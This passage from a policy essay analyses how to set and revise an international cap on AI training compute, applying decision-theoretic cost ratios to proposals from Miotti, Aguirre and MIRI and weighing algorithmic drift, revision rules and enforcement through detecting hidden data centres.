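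Evidence from existing models goes out of date in the same way. Even if a 10^27 FLOP model built with this year's methods is certainly safe, one built with the methods of two years from now may not be. At the threefold annual rate, the evidence would by then show safety only up to about 10^26 FLOP.

### Progress after pre-training

The compute level at which danger begins can also fall without any change in pre-training. Ho cites an estimate that individual post-training techniques usually improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained the equivalent of about ten times more training compute on some science and mathematics tests. On the illustrative curve, an unexpected tenfold gain raises the chance that danger begins below the R = 99 cap from 1% to 5%. Developers can also apply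 such techniques to existing models, which a limit on new pre-training does not prevent.

Running a finished model for longer can also make it more capable, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI says that governments may have to monitor how people run models if longer runs make them dangerous. If such runs take a great deal of compute, they may be possible only in large data centres, which a treaty would monitor anyway.

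In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Ho points out that distillation doesn't by itself push capabilities past those of the larger model, so it is mainly a problem when the cap is below the frontier. Developers could then use existing models to train new ones that comply with the cap.

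A cap's effect depends partly on which computation counts toward it. For the EU's reporting threshold, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend that when a finished model is used to teach a new one, the computation the teacher performs for the new model should count, but the teacher's own training should not. That may be reasonable for deciding who files a report, but under a cap it would let a developer inherit most of the benefit of a training run that the law now forbids. A ban on training with the outputs of models above the cap would close this gap, but Erben and colleagues warn that auditors would find it hard to tell whether a dataset contains such outputs.

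### Slowing the drift

A treaty can limit research as well as training. The plan Barnett analyses would restrict research that makes AI more capable in general or makes it easier to spread one training run across many small sites. Barnett thinks governments would need some such limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. Without them, the cap must keep falling as algorithms improve, and developers eventually need so few chips that inspectors can't find them.

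If limits on research reduced the yearly gain from better algorithms from threefold to 1.3-fold, a cap meant to last five years would have to start only about 0.6 orders of magnitude lower, instead of 2.4. The cap itself might cause part of this slowdown, because a review of past advances described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest ones took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

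Enforcement would be difficult. Barnett suggests keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly, which is feasible because few people can advance the frontier. This would fail if they moved to countries outside the treaty or joined secret government programmes, and it would matter much less once AI systems could do the research themselves. In Tadepalli's simulations, automated research keeps accelerating with no added compute in 49% of cases, although the model leaves out limits that scarce training compute might impose. If progress can accelerate like that, a schedule based on past rates could quickly become far too permissive.

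### A cap that can change

A government can revise its cap as it learns more, unlike the newspaper seller, who orders only once. Economists have studied such choices since 1974, when Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, showed that an irreversible decision calls for more caution if its consequences are uncertain. According to *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2024), researchers who later studied climate policy concluded that countries should cut emissions more now if they will know more in the future.

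Expecting to revise a compute cap soon lowers the best starting cap, because revision shortens the time people go without benefits if the cap is too low. Suppose a government expects a cap to last ten years and estimates R at 9, which puts the cap at 10^26.1 FLOP on the illustrative curve. If a research programme will instead reveal within a year how much compute is dangerous, a cap that is too low deprives people of one year of benefits rather than ten. A catastrophe in that first year would still be permanent, so R rises to 90 and the starting cap falls to 10^24.6 FLOP.

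This argument fails if a cap set too high is as easy to undo as one set too low. If fraud or hacking losses stop soon after the government lowers the cap, revision shortens both kinds of loss and R stays about the same. The argument also fails if the government would never raise the cap, because people would then miss the benefits for as long as under a permanent cap.

The information must also arrive while the cap is low. Years without a catastrophe at the present frontier provide little evidence about larger models, because they leave the hazard rate above that frontier unchanged. Raising the cap would provide direct evidence, but that evidence could be a catastrophe. A government that starts low should therefore fund research that doesn't depend on larger models, such as tests of dangerous abilities in existing models and studies of how those abilities grow with compute.

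### When a catastrophe may already be under way

In Liski and Salanié's 2026 model, a planner controls a quantity, such as the stock of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, that triggers a catastrophe if it crosses an unknown threshold. The catastrophe happens after a random delay, and until then the planner cannot see whether the threshold has been crossed. Liski and Salanié compare the planner to a skater on thin ice, who can still turn back after the ice starts to crack, and who suffers less if it breaks close to the shore.

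The *legacy of the past* is the chance that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe. It falls as time passes without a catastrophe, and it is higher if the planner reached the present level recently. On the illustrative curve, there is a 25% chance that danger begins below a frontier of 10^27 FLOP. If developers had gone straight to that level and the average delay between trigger and catastrophe were two years, the legacy would be 17% after one year without a catastrophe and 3% after five. But the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, so about 20 of those 25 percentage points come from levels that developers reached in the last two years. The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore only weak evidence that those levels are safe.

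Write π for the legacy, b for the benefit of one more step, and h for the hazard rate. Let M be the damage from a catastrophe at the present level, and m the amount by which one more step would increase that damage. Leaving out discounting, Liski and Salanié's condition for stopping at a new high is

b = π · m + (1 − π) · h · M

The first term on the right covers the case where a catastrophe is already coming and going further makes it worse. The second covers the case where the threshold is still ahead and going further might cross it. The right choice depends on the level at which each term alone would equal the benefit. Setting π = 0 gives the level at which to stop if nothing has gone wrong yet, and setting π = 1 gives the level to aim for if catastrophe is certain to follow.

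#### If cutting back does little to limit the damage

The level to aim for is then higher than the level at which to stop, so a planner who starts low should keep raising the limit and eventually hold it somewhere between the two. A higher legacy leads to a higher final limit, because if a catastrophe is probably coming anyway, people might as well enjoy the benefits first. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. In one of their examples, a carbon budget of unknown size, having no limit is best if the legacy is high enough.

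A training cap may fit this description if it is the government's only tool. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few, and that other countries could never verify that its owner had deleted every copy. Lowering the cap would leave such a model in place.

But on the illustrative curve, the argument does not currently justify raising the cap. The frontier, at 10^27 FLOP, is already far above the level at which developers should stop. If a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as a tenfold step is good, however far developers have gone, then m is zero and the hazard rate at the frontier is about 28% per step. Another step would be worthwhile only if the legacy were above about 96%, meaning that it is almost certainly too late already. Otherwise, the best policy is to hold.

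#### If cutting back limits the damage

When damage depends strongly on the level at which the catastrophe strikes, the order of the two levels reverses, and lowering the limit first can be best. If no catastrophe occurs, the legacy falls and the planner gradually allows the old level again. A planner who has already passed the stopping level should never exceed the previous high. In this case, a higher legacy calls for a longer and deeper cut but does not change the final limit.

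Lowering the limit cannot undo a crossing, so in the carbon example the decision to cut depends only on the term π · m. If the legacy is 3.3%, which corresponds to a 10% chance that danger below the frontier would have gone unnoticed, cutting is worthwhile if each step down avoids damage worth more than about 30 steps of benefit. The percentile rule put the cap below existing models at the same ratio of damage to benefit.

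AI fits this case better if governments can also restrict the use of existing models, or if the worst harm would come from more capable successors. The argument for temporarily lowering the cap is therefore much stronger when governments also have some power to withdraw existing models.

The limit has to be on capability. If the cap stays at 10^27 FLOP while algorithms improve threefold a year, developers can train models with new, untested capabilities every year. If a government lowered the cap for three years and then wanted to return to the old level of capability, it would have to set the new cap at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, because algorithms would be 27 times as efficient.

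Liski and Salanié assume that nobody can stop a catastrophe once someone has triggered it, and that the delay before it occurs doesn't depend on how far past the threshold anyone has gone. Neither assumption has to be true of AI, since testers might find a dangerous model in time to prevent a catastrophe, and a much more capable model might cause harm sooner.

Later governments would also need to know what earlier ones allowed. Guillouet and Martimort study successive decision-makers who face an unknown threshold of this kind. When they cannot observe whether their predecessors departed from the expected course, they act more cautiously than they should. A register of large training runs, with dates and methods, would let a regulator estimate what its predecessors allowed instead of guessing.

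### How to revise a cap

Among the ways to update the EU's reporting threshold that Erben and colleagues compare is an automatic rule that keeps it at one-tenth the compute of the largest known training run. That makes sense for a threshold meant to identify the most advanced models, but it would be dangerous for a cap. If the largest run grew fivefold a year, the cap would too, while the compute at which models become dangerous would fall about threefold, so the gap between them would shrink about fifteenfold a year.

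**Fixed review dates.** Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year with technical experts. Regular reviews leave time to examine the evidence, and developers can plan around them. But developers can also time their training runs and disclosures to influence the result, and a breakthrough may come just after a review. Erben and colleagues therefore lean towards a permanent expert body that can act at any time, though that takes more staff and makes the rules less predictable.

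Only some of their reasons for changing the threshold apply to a cap. They recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP partly because regulators can assess only so many models, and would lower it only as a last resort because a lower threshold would cover many older models. Regulators need not assess each model below a cap, so a staff shortage is no reason to raise it. Their point that society may learn to cope with a once-dangerous capability also applies to a cap, because such adaptation would raise danger onset.

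A law could automatically lower the cap threefold a year (0.48 tenfold steps) unless the regulator decides otherwise. The cap would then keep falling even if a review stalled or people pressed for a higher cap because the present one seemed to have worked. The weakness is that someone must choose the rate in advance. If better algorithms actually lower danger onset tenfold a year, a cap set for R = 99 and lowered threefold a year has a 5% chance of being above danger onset after two years. That is five times the intended 1%, but a cap that never changes would have a 16% chance.

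A regulator could measure the drift directly by training models each year with the same compute and the best current methods, then testing how much they had improved. Existing data can't replace this experiment because the estimates vary too widely. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimates of the yearly improvement at fixed compute range from 0.1 to 1.6 points on its capability scale.

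**Capability tests.** The law could also require an immediate cut in the cap if tests show that a model below it has a specified ability. This would catch progress from any source, including post-training and longer run times. But tests may give little warning because results can jump, as OpenAI models' results did on the Zero Energy network. The trigger should therefore be an ability, such as doing a large part of an AI researcher's work, that is likely to appear well before the dangerous one.

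Passing and failing such a test should have different consequences. A dangerous result is direct evidence that models become dangerous at less compute than people thought, while a reassuring result may only mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's abilities, and it provides little evidence about larger models. The safest combination of rules lowers the cap gradually by default, lowers it at once after a dangerous result, and raises it only after a review finds positive evidence of safety.

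A sudden cut would also affect training runs already under way, which Erben and colleagues say typically take two to six months. They recommend publishing the expected range of future thresholds so that developers can plan. For a cap, the law should also say in advance that runs already under way must stop if a new limit forbids them. Otherwise, each announcement of a possible cut would give developers a reason to start their largest runs early.

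## Working out what cost ratio a proposed cap implies

People who propose a compute cap usually give a number and some reasons for caution, but no cost ratio. Turning the percentile rule round gives the ratio at which their number would be the best choice. If F(C) is the chance that danger begins below the cap, then

R = (1 − F(C)) / F(C)

On the illustrative curve, the chance that danger begins below 10^24 FLOP is 0.38%, so a cap at that level implies an R of about 260. For a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the chance is 25% and the implied R is about 3. Both figures leave out the evidence from existing models. None of the proposals discussed here contains such a calculation, so these ratios come from applying the rule and are not the proposers' stated views.

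The R implied by a low cap depends heavily on the width of the curve. If the standard deviation is 1 tenfold step instead of 1.5, the R implied by 10^24 rises from 260 to about 32,000. If it is 2.5, R falls to about 17. Under the rule, large changes in R move the cap only modestly, so small changes in the cap imply large changes in R. Even rounding matters, because someone whose best cap was anywhere between 10^23.5 and 10^24.5 would probably write 10^24, and on the illustrative curve those limits correspond to ratios of about 740 and 100.

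### What a number reveals about its author

Economists and statisticians have studied a similar problem with forecasts. A central bank may publish a single figure for growth without saying whether it is an average, a median or something more cautious. If the bank always gives its 10th percentile, growth should fall below the forecast about one time in ten. Anyone with a long record of forecasts and outcomes can therefore estimate the percentile by counting how often growth fell below the forecast.

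Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2019), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, developed a method of this kind and applied it to the US Federal Reserve's growth forecasts and to rainfall forecasts for London. They allowed the percentile to vary with circumstances, and found that both sets of forecasts tended to be exaggerated when something extreme seemed likely. But they argue that forecasts and outcomes alone can never identify the forecaster's loss function, because many loss functions have the same best forecast. At most, a researcher can infer which feature of the probability distribution the forecaster reports, and only after assuming what kind of feature it is, such as a percentile or the equivalent for squared losses.

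A compute cap provides much less to work with. There is one number and no outcome, and the proposer's probability curve is usually unknown. Even someone who knew the curve would have to guess the kind of loss. On the illustrative curve, a cap of 10^24 is best in all three of these cases:

| Kind of loss | What a cap of 10^24 implies |
|---|---|
| Both losses grow steadily with the error | Each step of overshoot costs 260 times as much as a step of undershoot |
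| Both losses grow with the square of the error | An overshoot costs about 2,300 times as much as an undershoot of equal size |
| Any overshoot causes the whole loss at once | The catastrophe costs as much as about 130 steps of benefit |

The calculation is more useful for questioning the proposer. Under the percentile rule, anyone who believes R is 99 and considers 10^24 the best cap must also believe there is a 1% chance that danger begins below 10^24, whatever the rest of their curve looks like. The estimates of R for AI ran from about 2 to more than 2,000, so the corresponding chance ranges from about 33% to less than 0.05%. A proposer who finds the implied chance absurd has to change either the cap or R.

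### Proposals from 10^24 to 10^27

In *Taking control* (2023), Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI made one of the earliest detailed proposals, a global cap of 10^24 FLOP, "around the size of ChatGPT", with an exception for a single international laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, credits the plan to Miotti and Wasil. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) has the same cap and regulates models above 10^21 FLOP. It requires governments to review the cap at least once a year, with the expectation that they will lower the figures as algorithms improve.

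Miotti identifies a harm from each error: somebody could develop human-level AI outside the international laboratory, or some safe AI development could be delayed. The text attributes the first to a cap that is "too low" and the second to one that is "too high", evidently by mistake. The case for a cap of 10^24 FLOP rests on GPT-4's human-level exam results, on experts who expected human-level AI within a few years, and on an old forecast that computers would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. Miotti adds that most AI development needs far less than 10^24 FLOP, so the cap would affect few people. These points suggest that danger might be close and that setting the cap too low would do little harm, but they would support 10^23 or 10^25 about as well.

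The exception for the laboratory can also raise R. If the laboratory can build larger models once it knows how to do so safely, and share the benefits, a low cap on everyone else does less harm than a complete ban would.

The April 2025 edition of *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, sets a much higher cap than Miotti's earlier one, prohibiting training only above 10^27 FLOP, according to a table of proposed limits in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). On a fixed curve, the implied R falls from 260 to 3. But *A Narrow Path* had other authors, and it also requires licences from 10^25 FLOP and limits computing speed, so the drop doesn't show that Miotti had come to think catastrophe almost 90 times less important.

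Anthony Aguirre also changed his number between versions of his essay. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, suggested that 10^25 FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 took, might mark the line between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them. In the 2025 version, Keep the Future Human's *Chapter 8* starts the cap a hundred times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. A footnote explains that this was more than any existing system had used, and the chapter says a larger or smaller number might turn out to be justified. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* describe one way to implement the cap, in which an international agency could lower it as algorithms improve or raise it given something close to a proof of safety.

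Aguirre's cap is stricter than the number alone suggests, because it counts all the computation behind a model, including the training of any larger model that supplied its training data. The cap is only a backstop against runaway superintelligence. Keep the Future Human concedes that the cap might still allow some dangerous systems, and relies on strict legal liability and licensing to deal with those.

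Such safeguards lower p, the chance that crossing danger onset leads to catastrophe, and R falls roughly in proportion. To explain the whole difference between 10^24 and 10^27 on the illustrative curve, they would have to cut p by a factor of nearly 90, for example from 75% to under 1%, which is a lot to expect of liability law. Two proposers could instead agree about R but place danger onset a factor of 1,000 apart, which is well within the range of published forecasts.

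When Aguirre proposed his cap in 2025, it left developers room to train larger models, but the largest models of late 2026 have probably reached it.

The table adds two other proposals. The review of treaty proposals gives Bilge's limit as 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Koopmanschap and Barten list a limit of 10^25 FLOP from Al Ramiah and colleagues.

| Cap in FLOP | Proposed by | R if the standard deviation is 1 | R if it is 1.5 | R if it is 2.5 |
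|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Miotti in 2023; MIRI in 2025 | 32,000 | 260 | 17 |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 740 | 43 | 8 |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | Bilge | 215 | 23 | 6 |
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues in 2025; Aguirre in 2025 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The two proposals in the first row are less similar than they seem. If the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold a year, the compute at which danger begins was about 27 times higher in late 2023 than it is now. Moving the illustrative curve up by that amount raises the ratio implied by Miotti's original cap from 260 to nearly 7,000.

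### Why MIRI chose 10^24

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of the draft agreement MIRI published in November 2025. The agreement would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor training from 10^22 FLOP. The 2026 conference version keeps both thresholds, but MIRI says it is not tied to them.

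The cap seems at first to conflict with MIRI's belief that today's frontier models are not yet dangerous. The largest known training run at the time had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the cap. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it would take nearly six years before a model trained at the cap could match the one from that run. MIRI expected the agreement to take effect in one to two years. Progress over that period accounts for a factor of 3 to 9, which leaves a factor of 56 to 167 unexplained.

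The gap is much smaller if one compares the cap with efficient models instead of the largest one. Scher and colleagues note that developers had trained some near-frontier models with only slightly more than 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. At the threefold rate, a model trained at the cap would match these in about a year and a half. If the aim is to keep new models below the late-2025 frontier, which MIRI recommends as a precaution, this arithmetic implies a cap of roughly 10^24, with a thin margin. Efficient models are arguably the better comparison because danger onset is defined by the most skilful developer. But they were only near the frontier, and it is unclear how much the remaining distance matters.

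Faster progress would fill the whole 500-fold gap in two years if the required compute fell about 22-fold a year. MIRI's later study of catch-up progress forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, which would come to 400-fold if it continued for two years. Catch-up progress is the relevant kind here because the question is how soon a small new model could match a large old one. But the forecast was very uncertain, and if the agreement took effect after only one year, a 25-fold gap would remain.

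A cap below today's models makes sense if MIRI has limited confidence in them, but its proposed agreement would leave those models in use. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues explain that developers have released many of them for download, so nobody can stop people from using them. The agreement instead bans further training of old models beyond 10^23 FLOP.

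The implied ratio R rises as MIRI becomes more confident that any danger below the present frontier would have been noticed. If the chance of missing it is 10%, the chance that danger begins below 10^24 falls to about 0.05%, and R rises from 260 to about 2,000. If the chance of missing it is 1%, R is about 20,000. If danger would certainly have been noticed, no ratio is high enough to justify the cap.

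The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, possibly for decades, and some research would probably continue in secret. Scher and colleagues describe the low cap as "a buffer against algorithmic progress". They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Two inventions of that size would use up nearly all of the factor of 56 that remains after two years of threefold annual progress. If secret research instead cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.3 a year, the same buffer would last about 15 years.

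The buffer would matter less if governments could easily lower the cap. Under the draft, the head of the agreement's technical body can change it at once in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, both the United States and China must approve the change. A commenter on *On the Gladstone Report* argues more generally that regulators are very unlikely ever to lower a compute threshold, so they should start well below the level that current algorithms suggest.

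A low cap gives some protection if a developer secretly runs an approved training job for too long. It gives little protection against hidden data centres, because their owners would ignore a cap at any level. At the speeds MIRI assumes, 10,000 hidden H100 chips could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in a year, 300 times the cap. The draft deals with that risk mainly by requiring every cluster of more than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility.

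Together, these reasons explain more than the whole gap, so the cap is defensible, but we can't infer MIRI's cost ratio from it. If a cap includes a buffer for future progress, the cost ratio it implies is also less extreme than it seems. If the agreement took effect a year from now, the ratio implied by a cap of 10^24 would be about 105 if the compute level at which danger begins had fallen threefold by then, and about 27 if it had fallen 20-fold.

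Scher and colleagues refer to the "massive negative effect" of setting the cap too high, and argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. But that argument concerns the total risk from AI, so it supports having an agreement but does little to show whether the limit should be 10^24 or 10^25. Several of the costs they concede, such as the loss of America's lead in AI and the leaking of secrets to inspectors, would also be much the same under either cap.

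### Driving towards a cliff in fog

In MIRI's version of the fog comparison, the driver knows there is a cliff ahead but has almost no idea how far away it is, and should therefore slam on the brakes.

A driver who doesn't know how far away a cliff is should compare the chance of reaching the edge in the next stretch of road with the value of driving that stretch. If the edge could be anywhere in the next thousand kilometres, one more metre is almost certainly safe, so not knowing the distance is a weaker reason to brake than it sounds. For compute, though, the argument for stopping still holds. Suppose the frontier is safe and danger is equally likely to begin anywhere in the ten tenfold steps above it. The next step then carries a 10% risk, and stopping is right if a catastrophe would do more than ten times as much harm as the step would do good. Lowering the risk to 1% would require spreading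 the possibilities over a hundred tenfold steps, far more computation than anyone could ever perform.

The comparison also fits less well because a driver who stops loses a few minutes, whereas MIRI's halt could last for decades. At a 3% discount rate, the loss from going without a benefit for thirty years is about 2.3 times the loss from going without it for ten, and R falls by the same factor. This correction is modest, and someone who starts from a high R can accept it.

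The more important difference is that braking only stops the car, while a cap of 10^24 FLOP puts it into reverse, by a factor of 500. A driver on solid ground has no reason to back up. To justify reversing, MIRI has to add something to the analogy, and the best candidate is that the cliff edge is moving towards the car. At the threefold rate, the compute level at the edge falls to about a third each year, so the driver must keep backing up to stay the same distance away. Two years of this would justify a cap of about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Justifying the further reduction to 10^24 depends on faster progress, doubt that the current level is safe, or the buffer against later research. The fog argument is therefore a strong case for going no further, but only part of the case for MIRI's number.

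### Objections to a very low cap

A commenter on MIRI's LessWrong post notes that 10^24 is far below the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and expects critics to dismiss it as outside the range of acceptable policy. The commenter suspects that legislators chose those thresholds for political feasibility rather than safety. A co-author replies that the post could help here because it concentrated on the safety analysis.

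Reporting thresholds are a poor guide to where a ban should start, but the comparison is a serious political objection, because a government would be banning models that developers don't even have to report today. Scher and colleagues offer precedents for limits below what countries already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than four thousand warheads. But those treaties reduced stocks of weapons, while MIRI's treaty would leave existing models in place.

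Another commenter thinks the cap should depend mainly on what governments can enforce. If 10^20 FLOP were enough to build a superintelligence, as the commenter considers possible, a single H100 could supply that in 27 hours. No inspector could prevent this, so a sensible plan should not depend on preventing it. MIRI agrees that higher caps are easier to monitor, but says it chose not to weigh this heavily. It also admits that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters of 16 H100s. To address falling compute requirements, the draft would restrict the research that causes them.

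Koopmanschap and Barten show that data centres quickly become harder to detect as they get smaller. Satellites can reliably find those with about 10,000 H100s or more, because they need large and unusual cooling equipment. A facility with 1,000 has cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner is hiding it. They expect tracking newly made chips to remain practical for longer, since only a few companies can make them.

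These figures suggest a rough lower limit for caps that satellites could help enforce. At MIRI's assumed speeds, 10,000 H100s take two years to perform about 6 × 10^26 operations. If the cap were lower, a developer willing to train for that long could secretly exceed it with a cluster too small for satellites to find reliably, and inspectors would have to rely on chip records, informants and searches.

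The percentile rule assumes that developers obey the cap. If governments can enforce only caps above some level, and the best cap is lower, they should choose the lowest one they can enforce, because the expected loss grows with the distance from the best cap. The R calculated from such a cap is only a minimum, since its proposers might have wanted a lower cap. If a cap includes a deliberate buffer, as MIRI's does, the R calculated without allowing for the buffer is too high.
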